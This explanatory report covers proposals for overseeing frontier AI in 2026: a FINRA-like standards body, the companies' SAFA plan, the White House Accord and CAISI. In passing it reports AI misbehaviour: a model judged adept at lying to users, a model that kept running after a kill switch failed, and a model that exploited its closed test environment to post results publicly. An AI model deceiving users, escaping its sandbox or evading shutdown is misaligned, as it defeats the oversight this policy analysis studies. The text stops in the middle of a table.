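# Non-governmental institutions for AI safety, and whether international cooperation can replace state regulation

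## What overseeing frontier AI involves, and who does it now

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at a given time. A few developers build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For several years, governments, researchers and the companies have argued over who should check that the models are safe. Some want governments to write binding rules. Others would give the work to a private body, as a private organization already polices American stockbrokers. Others would rely on an international agreement that holds every developer to the same limits. As of late 2026, the developers do most of the checking themselves, under a few laws and a larger number of voluntary commitments.

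### Frontier models and the harms in question

Most laws define a frontier model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. California's law applies above 10^26 operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The European Union's strictest duties begin at 10^25, a tenth as much. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI counted three models above California's threshold and around fifteen between the two thresholds, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals.

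Developers can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, but compute is a poor and worsening guide to what the model can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations, some far fewer, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). Some of the strongest models on the market may therefore fall below California's threshold. The law could still cover Anthropic, since a company needs only one model above the threshold to qualify, but the duty to publish a safety report before release applies to each frontier model separately.

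Governments can instead measure capability directly. As Just Security describes, an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 told the National Security Agency to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. The agency was also told to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" subject to government review before release. Better training methods do not make such a test outdated, but a developer learns the score only once the model exists, and outsiders cannot tell what the threshold is.

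The proposals address a short list of harms. Every American state bill in the CSIS comparison covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model carries out with little human control. Most add loss of control, meaning that a model acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot readily stop it. The bills' thresholds for a "catastrophic" event are 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage. European rules also cover mass manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

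AI cyberattacks are already on record. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Incidents involving loss of control have been milder. On September 20, 2026, an automated kill switch failed and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a digest from the law firm Fladgate. The risk from biological weapons is harder to judge because the first real incident could be the catastrophe, so an overseer has to act on test results and expert opinion.

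### Six functions of an overseer

Aviation and medicine have lived with dangerous products for a long time, and their institutions show what the job consists of.

1. Writing standards. Somebody has to say what counts as safe enough. American aviation rules require that a full airliner can empty in 90 seconds with half its exits blocked.
2. Obtaining information. A drug manufacturer in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a serious, unexpected side effect within 15 days of learning of it.
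3. Testing. In Europe, government laboratories check samples from vaccine batches before the batches reach clinics, whatever the manufacturer's own tests showed.
4. Deciding on release. A new medicine cannot go on sale in the United States until the FDA approves it. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, floated a similar licence for AI models in 2026, and industry and other White House officials pushed back, as CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts.
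5. Penalizing breaches. A medical board can take away a doctor's licence.
6. Answering to the public. After an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes what it finds, including findings that embarrass the aviation regulator.

One body does not have to perform all six functions. The Transportation Safety Board cannot fine an airline or write a rule, and much of its value comes from being independent of the regulator that can. But the functions depend on one another. Penalties are useless if nobody learns of the breach, and a tester with no say over release can only report findings that may be ignored.

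### What it would mean to replace state regulation

The debate combines two questions that are better treated separately. The first is whether private bodies can do a government's work, which depends on their powers and incentives. A private body cannot search an office or fine a company that never joined, and it may depend on fees from the firms it judges. The second is whether cooperation, among states or among developers, can do that work, which competition makes difficult. A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and governments have the same worry about other countries. When the Chinese startup Moonshot AI presented its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, warned that the United States could lose its lead if it slowed its own innovation, according to Income Magazine's Romanian report *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra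 accesului la cele mai avansate modele*.

Oversight can be cooperative, as an international agency run by governments would be, or private, as a firm auditing one developer under one country's law would be. Some arrangements are both. Fladgate reports, for example, that OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a binding contract to stress-test each other's commercial models.

In most of the world, "state regulation" means binding rules made by any government. In American usage, it often means rules made by individual states, such as California or New York, rather than by the federal government. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft federal bill that would have increased state regulation in the first sense and reduced it in the second. It set transparency rules for frontier models and, for three years, preempted (overrode) the American states' own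 laws on developing them. AI Central's *Passing The Buck* describes how both parties attacked the preemption clause, some members because it went too far and others because it did not go far enough. The question of whether private bodies or treaties can replace state regulation uses the first sense, which covers federal statutes, Californian statutes and the European Union's AI Act.

To replace state regulation, an arrangement would have to perform all six functions with no binding national law behind it. An arrangement that performs some of them alongside such a law is a complement. The European Union's Code of Practice is a complement because it explains how companies can meet duties that the AI Act imposes on them whether or not they sign the code. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), which the leaders of six companies signed with President Trump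 on September 29, 2026, is closer to an attempted substitute. The signers promised internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by their boards. The Accord created no legal requirement, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Just Security argues that binding unwilling developers is the one thing a safety regime exists to do, and that a voluntary regime cannot do it. In September 2026, Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute for testing before release, and the institute, which works by voluntary agreement, could not require it to. The same month, OpenAI cancelled its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests showed that it was adept at lying to users. Companies do sometimes restrain themselves voluntarily, even at real cost,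 but they choose when to do so.

### Who does what in late 2026

Developers' own safety teams do most of the work of overseeing frontier AI, and nobody clearly has the job of answering to the public for it. These teams write the safety standards, run most of the tests and usually decide when a model is ready. Non-profit evaluators such as METR examine some models and incidents, with whatever access the developer grants. Government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom test models under voluntary agreements. A few laws, chiefly California's and the European Union's, carry penalties and require developers to hand over information. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect later. The Accord's signers have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

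How much outsiders can learn varies a good deal. METR recently investigated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most shaped METR's view of the risk, so the public saw the headline number but not all of the reasoning.

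The American government's tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In a May 2026 announcement CAISI counted more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them of models that the public had not seen. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that its staff can measure what a model is able to do and not only what it is willing to do. That is better access than most outsiders get. The office is small, however. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had begun asking staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political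 pressure on the findings; others think that a place closer to the president could bring the office more money. (The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but the older name remains in use.)

The decision on release is the most confused of the six functions. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to AI Central's *Reauthorized*, the department withdrew the order on June 30, after the company showed that the same method worked on competing models. While the order was in force, the White House asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to approved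 partners. OpenAI agreed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was clearing access "customer by customer" (Gold 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*).

Officials and critics disagree about whether the government controls AI releases. A White House official said in July that the administration does not approve releases, that testing is voluntary and that companies decide when to launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. The critics' description fits June better, since one company lost its products for over two weeks and another changed its launch plans at the government's request. But OpenAI made its own decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra in September, which suggests an unwritten power that the government uses occasionally. The administration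 finished a framework for testing models in August. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found in mid-October that it was still unpublished and that nobody outside the administration could say which models it covered.

### Five positions and five disputed points

Each of the main proposals would hand some of the six functions to somebody new.

- A standards body that the industry funds and a government agency supervises. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that polices American brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission.
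- A body or pact that the companies run alone. The Accord is one example. Another is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning in September 2026.
- Private auditors that a government licenses to check developers against safety standards, often under the name of independent verification organizations. Two bills before Congress, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on them.
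- Binding rules that a government makes and enforces itself. A third proposal, the draft SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.
- An international institution or agreement, which would go further than the promises that governments and companies have made at AI summits since 2023.

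People combine these freely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the Accord in September. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that in November Amodei proposed five minimum elements for legislation and opposed broad preemption of US state laws.

The disagreements concern five questions. The first is whether a body can judge the companies that fund it. The second is whether companies keep commitments that no law enforces, and the best evidence on this is their record of past promises. The third is what outsiders can find out about models that exist only on the developer's computers. The fourth is how competition law should treat agreements between developers on safety standards. When Amodei asked for a narrow exemption for such agreements, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" and warned that people could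 see it as "moat digging", a way for the leading companies to shut out newcomers. The fifth is how to enforce rules across borders. A treaty binds the governments that sign it, but each government still needs a way to make the companies on its territory obey.

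## An industry-funded standards body supervised by government

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposes a private body to test frontier models in the United States. AI companies would fund the body and the federal government would supervise it. Hassabis modeled it on FINRA, and the idea soon became known as "a FINRA for AI". He gave up running Google's AI work in August but still chairs Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

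Others had already proposed similar bodies. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, dates his version to April. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggested a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, citing as precedents the body that sets reliability rules for the electric grid and the state bar associations that oversee lawyers. The FARO would set standards, review companies' procedures and oversee audits before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, described those audits as voluntary. Hassabis went further, proposing a body that would develop its own tests and could eventually keep a model off the American market.

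### The plan step by step

The body would first decide which models to cover by choosing a set of benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) and setting the scores that make a model "Frontier-class". It would update the benchmarks as models improve. Weaker models would be exempt, which would spare most startups and university researchers. The same rules would apply to American and foreign models, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

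In the first stage, developers would voluntarily share each frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release. This is a maximum, so a developer could share a model only a few days before launch and still comply. President Trump's executive order of June 2 sets the same limit for voluntary government testing. Earlier drafts of the order had allowed 90 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. The cut leaves testers less time to find problems, but David Sacks, the White House adviser, called it "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their launches.

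The staff would measure how much a model could help people carry out cyberattacks, develop biological weapons or cause other serious harm. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would join the national security tests. The staff would also look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards when acting on its own. Hassabis also wants the body to check that developers watermark AI-generated images and that people can read a model's reasoning.

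He expects the tests to change about every three months at first, since models soon reach top scores on old ones. The staff would start by consulting the developers on test design. Later they would write held-out tests, which the developers never see and so cannot train their models to pass.

The second stage would begin once the tests had proved "effective and robust". A frontier model would then have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis writes that this "could quickly follow", but he sets no date and does not say who would decide whether the tests were ready. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and scientific director of the safety nonprofit LawZero, objected to this gap. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him asking for a clear and precise roadmap from the voluntary stage to the mandatory one, and for independent audits of whether companies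 meet the standards.

Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid researchers and a lot of computing power. Hassabis wants independent experts, including winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, to hold most of the board seats. Representatives of industry, government and open-source developers would hold the rest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He told Axios he wanted the body operating before the end of 2026.

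The body would also help developers fix serious flaws discovered after release, and it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger called for one. This would be its most far-reaching power, but Hassabis mentions it only briefly and does not explain who would order a slowdown or what would happen to a developer that refused.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private nonprofit corporation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Most brokers must belong to it to do business, and the industry funds it. As Thomas describes, its board has 10 governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with a member firm.

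FINRA's staff draft the rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve them. The SEC can add to a rule or delete parts of it. Once approved, a rule binds every member with the force of law. FINRA's examiners inspect firms and investigate suspected breaches, and its hearing officers decide contested cases. It can fine a firm or expel it. A firm that loses can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

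Congress built this system in stages, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. The Maloney Act extended the arrangement to trading outside the exchanges and led to the creation of FINRA's predecessor. Self-policing left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review the private bodies' decisions, change their rules and enforce the law directly.

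The courts have recently pushed in the same direction. In Alpine Securities' case against FINRA, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Because expulsion can end a broker's business, the judges wanted a public official to review the case first.

### What the plan takes from FINRA

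Hassabis borrows FINRA's funding and its majority of independent board members. He says much less about its powers of compulsion.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's body | Does it need a statute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary at first; later, any developer that wants to deploy a frontier model in the US must take part | Yes, to compel anyone |
| Funding | The industry pays | Mostly industry; no formula | Only if payment is compulsory |
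| Rules | FINRA writes them; the SEC approves or changes them | The body writes the tests; the supervisor's role is undefined | Yes, if the rules are to bind |
| Inspection | Examiners inspect firms and investigate breaches | Staff test models before release | Yes, to demand models or records |
| Penalties | Fines and expulsion | No fines mentioned; later, a model that fails stays off the US market | Yes |
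| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | None described | Yes |
| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Mostly independent experts | No |

FINRA's power over unwilling firms comes from acts of Congress. Without them it would be a voluntary association that writes standards and inspects only what its members agree to show it. The AI industry already has such an association, the Frontier Model Forum, which includes every major American developer except xAI. According to an earlier Lawfare article, the Forum has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight.

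The SEC could not supervise AI developers under its existing powers. Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them. That seems too strong, since the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises the electric grid's private standards body. But Congress granted these powers one industry at a time, and Thomas concludes that only new legislation could make membership in an AI standards body compulsory and its rules binding.

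Thomas sees a way to start without Congress. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government organize industry for national defense, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. Federal agencies could then buy AI only from companies that follow the agreed standards. This would put pressure on developers that want government contracts, but very little on other developers.

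In its voluntary stage, Hassabis's body would perform two of an overseer's six functions, writing standards and testing, and part of a third, obtaining information. Its staff would see a finished model for a few weeks, but Hassabis gives them no right to see company records or models that a developer uses only internally. This is a serious gap because some of the worst behavior on record has come from unreleased models. Kahn describes an OpenAI model in internal testing that spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its closed test environment so that it could post its results on a public website. A review tied to release would have come too late to catch this.

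The second stage would add a decision on release, which a statute would have to back. The only penalty would be exclusion from the American market. The mandatory version would therefore complement national law. The voluntary version could operate without such a law but would be a weak substitute for one. Hassabis encourages developers to publish technical details of their models but does not require the body to publish its findings.

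### Who supervises the body, and whether the Constitution allows it

Thomas fills in many of the missing details. He would have the supervisor decide which developers the rules cover, whereas Hassabis leaves the choice of benchmarks to the body itself. Thomas worries that established companies would set that boundary to suit themselves, because it determines who bears the costs and who votes on the rules. He would start with models trained on at least 10^26 operations, a threshold that by his count only a handful of models on the market reach. He concedes that compute measures the scale of training, not what a model can do, so he would have the supervisor switch to a capability test later.

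Thomas proposes funding the body through a levy on the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. No single AI developer could then threaten to withdraw its contribution. Staff would examine models at every stage, from training data to use after release, and models for internal use would also have to pass safety tests. The body would carry out routine inspections and impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the government supervisor would keep the power to impose large fines and suspend models already in use.

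He would build that supervisor out of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. The SEC knows how to oversee a private regulator but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

Thomas also prefers a private board, expecting it to be better protected from politics than any federal agency. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but cannot dismiss a nonprofit's board.

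*One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argues that the same feature makes the design unconstitutional. Morgan is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which has argued in a friend-of-the-court brief that FINRA is unlawful. The Constitution's Appointments Clause governs how officials who wield executive power are appointed, usually by presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. FINRA's examiners and rule-writers enforce federal law but are not appointed that way. If Morgan is right, Congress could not fix the problem by copying FINRA more closely.

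The Cato Institute reads the law less strictly. Courts have let private bodies assist with regulation as long as public officials keep the final say, and expect closer supervision as a private body's power grows. But close supervision brings the approvals, appeals and delays that using a private body was supposed to avoid. The Cato Institute therefore proposes several smaller bodies, each supervised by an agency that knows the field. The government's cybersecurity agency might supervise one and the health department another, while CAISI set minimum standards for all of them. The government would make any decision to fine a developer or block a model, or review it before it took effect.

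Dividing the work this way suits cyberattacks and biological weapons better than loss of control, which no existing agency specializes in. It could also lead developers to seek the most lenient supervisor, a danger the Cato Institute acknowledges.

These constitutional objections barely apply to Hassabis's first stage, since a body that tests models for willing companies exercises no government power. They do apply to the second stage, when the body could keep a product off the market. The more power the body had to stop a dangerous release, the more likely a developer would be to challenge it in court, and the better the developer's chances of winning would be.

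### Five unresolved questions

Nine days after Hassabis published his plan, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations and the Brookings Institution, examined its design in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Vinh Nguyen was previously the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute. The three accept that a body like FINRA could work, but they think whether anyone trusts it will depend on how five unsettled questions are answered.

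Independence comes first on their list, because the companies would be paying their own examiners, much as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's majority of public governors helps keep it independent, but a board's outlook can shift as its public members acquire conflicts of interest.

National security raises a problem that FINRA has never had. A report on how well a model can break into computer networks might be useful to an enemy in a way that a broker's accounts are not. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies. If the intelligence agencies controlled it too tightly, it could become an arm of theirs without their usual protections, but if they were too little involved, dangerous abilities might go unexamined until an adversary found them.

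The paper also argues that the body would probably have little legitimacy abroad. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo have little reason to accept the verdict of an organization funded by American companies. Americans might not trust it either if it ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

Access and talent are scarce as well. Evaluators now get access to a model only when its developer agrees, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement, and most people who know how to test frontier models already work in the private sector. Researchers also have no settled method for judging a frontier model, and a certificate may mean little three months later if the developer has changed the model.

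The main remedy that Nguyen and colleagues propose is to separate three jobs that Hassabis would give to one organization.

- Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies would go into writing them.
- Infrastructure is the shared software and equipment for running tests. Industry would pay for it, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that develops benchmarks, so that different evaluators' results are comparable.
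- Evaluation is the testing itself. Institutions with a record of public service would do it. The authors suggest pairing the RAND Corporation, which has long experience of classified research, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-rights nonprofit.

Under this arrangement, a developer could pay for the laboratory without influencing the pass mark. Companies would also have to commit both funding and model access for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that a developer unhappy with a result could not quietly withdraw either. The evaluators would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring because a single model's test scores quickly go out of date.

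The separation addresses the conflict of interest more directly than allocating board seats does. A practical weakness is that the proposal does not specify where the neutral money would come from. Government is the obvious source, but CAISI's small budget suggests that Congress and the White House have been willing to spend little. Thomas's levy on computing power would raise more, but it might not count as neutral because AI companies buy much of that power.

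### Support, opposition and the stalled order

Hassabis had spent months briefing officials and rival executives before he published, and the early response was warm. The Information reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the essay important and that Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful". Elon Musk called it a good starting point for discussions. Even Sacks, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred its proposal to direct government control, according to Kahn. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that Washington should regulate frontier developers but wanted a federal agency, like the one that oversees aviation, to do it.

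Some critics thought the plan too favorable to the industry. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argued that a self-regulatory organization should have a narrow role at most and warned against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* pointed out that Hassabis never explains how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. A rule about the American market would reach a Chinese company that wants American customers, but not a model that a foreign government builds for its own army.

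The White House was already working on its own version. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. Banks wanted protection from AI-driven cyberattacks, and developers wanted predictable rules after the government suddenly restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June. Officials had not decided what tests the regulator would require, who would fund it or what exactly the SEC would do.

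In August, officials circulated a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organization for frontier developers (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). The draft had reportedly stalled by August 28 (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body reportedly stall*).

The reason, which emerged in September, was that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Musk, who had praised the idea in July, had each spoken to Trump against it. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal story, reports that they worried about who would run the body and about concentrating power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their objection was partly self-interested, since Meta and Musk's xAI compete with those three companies, but it was also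 reasonable, because Hassabis would let the body decide which models its own rules cover. Trump did not agree to set it up, and said that same month that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president".

An executive order from Trump could have started the body's voluntary stage, but only an act of Congress could have given it FINRA's powers to require membership and impose binding rules. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning their own standards body, SAFA.

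## A standards body and a safety accord run by the companies alone

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted a standards body with federal oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they began planning one without it when the White House's draft order stalled. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House had told the three to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. Their plan, SAFA, became public on September 24, 2026. Five days later, President Trump and six companies signed the Accord. The government helped bring about both arrangements but does not supervise either of them.

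### The case for self-regulation

Developers now release new generations of frontier models weeks apart, and a rule that prescribes each technical safeguard could be obsolete soon after it takes effect, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. A private body can rewrite a standard as soon as its members agree, without waiting for Congress, which made little progress on AI before the November midterm elections.

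The companies also know their own models best and employ most of the people who can test them. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that industry insiders doubt CAISI has the expertise or money to examine increasingly complex systems. This view suits the industry, but CAISI's small budget makes it plausible.

Each company also has a selfish reason to care about its rivals' safety. A serious accident at one developer could expose all of them to lawsuits and harsh new laws. The government's restrictions on Anthropic and then OpenAI in June were a small-scale example. A developer that fears this should want minimum standards for everyone.

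Shared standards could also make it easier for companies to be cautious. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Anthropic separately delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. A trusted body that tells each developer what the others are doing might be enough if they are all willing to slow down as long as their rivals do. But if some would rather press ahead while the others slow down, somebody also has to be able to penalize them.

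The speed of AI development can also be an argument against self-policing. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, worries about self-policing because the time between model generations is short and serious safety problems could arise soon. He called it "no substitute for hard law", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). Fast-moving technology needs standards that are easy to change, but that doesn't mean companies should be free to ignore them.

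Some of the enthusiasm for self-policing comes from the prospect of profit rather than a concern with safety. At San Francisco's Tech Week in October, founders and investors welcomed the White House's hands-off approach because they expected it to raise profits at companies selling AI defense and security systems.

### The Frontier Model Forum

AI companies already run a safety organization of their own, the Frontier Model Forum. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the nonprofit in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its mission is to identify best practices and standards, support research and help companies share information, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

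Much of the Frontier Model Forum's output is research and advice. It lists a safety fund that began making research grants in April 2024 and a series of technical reports on safety frameworks. Developers use these frameworks to set out how they will manage severe risks. A Forum representative also testified to a House subcommittee on AI security in June 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum's most practical achievement is an agreement its member companies signed in March 2025 to warn one another of dangers specific to frontier AI. *FMF Information-Sharing* lists vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities among the dangers covered. A vulnerability might be a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) or an attempt to corrupt a model's training data. These warnings are useful because models from different companies often share weaknesses, as they did in June's Anthropic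 case.

But members choose what to share. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished information sharing, which can be informal and rests on mutual agreement about what is useful, from incident reporting, which is a formal notification. The Forum's agreement provides for sharing, so a company can keep quiet about an embarrassing incident without breaking any rule.

The Forum doesn't approve models for release or penalize its members. Three of its four founders are now planning a second organization, which suggests they don't think the Forum can do the job in its present form.

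### What SAFA is meant to do

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei called on September 12 for companies to coordinate on testing and audits, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work three days later and traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal. The Information got the body's name and most of the details from unnamed people familiar with the plan. 李 gives a fuller account of that reporting and lists four tasks.

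- Testing before release. SAFA would support outside evaluators who examine models before developers deploy them.
- Incident reporting. It would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- Existing promises. It would spell out what the companies' voluntary safety commitments require in practice.
- Auditors. It would decide which firms and individuals are qualified to audit a developer.

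The third task, turning vague promises into specific requirements, could be just as useful as testing. A promise to have "robust" safeguards is almost impossible to break, because nobody can say what would count as breaking it. If SAFA defined what such promises require, outsiders could at least tell when a company had fallen short.

The working group hasn't settled whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members want it to run tests alongside CAISI's existing ones, but nobody has decided how the two would divide the work. If SAFA only certifies other testers, it will need far less computing power and fewer specialists, who are scarce, but it will depend on what those testers can get developers to show them.

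Membership is also undecided. SAFA would choose the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment. The planners don't expect Meta or most open-source developers to join in the first round, although their models could come under the standards once they became capable enough. Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues that each company should answer for its own products. The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian rival, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel". Without Meta and the open-source developers, SAFA's standards would bind the companies that volunteered to write them but not some of those that most need persuading.

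Stan notes that the companies have not set out SAFA's enforcement powers. A private body without a statute could still get some power from contracts. Members could agree in advance to admit auditors, pay penalties or delay a release after a failed test, and a court could enforce the agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic's talks on a binding contract to test each other's models show that rivals will at least consider such an arrangement. But a contract can't bind a company that never signs it, and a member could refuse to renew when the terms became burdensome. An agreement among competitors to hold back products is also open to challenge under competition law.

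The people being considered for senior posts come from both political parties. 李 names Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded and runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

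Barnes and Christiano know the subject well, but both would have a stake in SAFA's decisions. METR would be an obvious candidate for certification as an auditor, and Christiano would be advising on standards for a company whose foundation he helps govern. SAFA could have them step aside from particular decisions. The pool of experts is so small that excluding everyone with a connection to a developer or evaluator might leave too few people to do the work.

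The three companies hoped to open SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. SAFA appears not to have opened by the first week of December. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that SAFA would solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution.

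### The Accord's four layers

The Accord is 308 words long. Its signers are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. Each signer promised four layers of checks.

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and they should stop models from breaking into computer systems.
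2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditors and sees that problems are fixed.

Banks and public companies have long worked this way, so that the managers who run a control aren't the only people who judge whether it works. This arrangement depends on staff feeling free to report bad news. In October, three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and they wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work".

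The signers set no dates in September but did so on December 3, at a meeting with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
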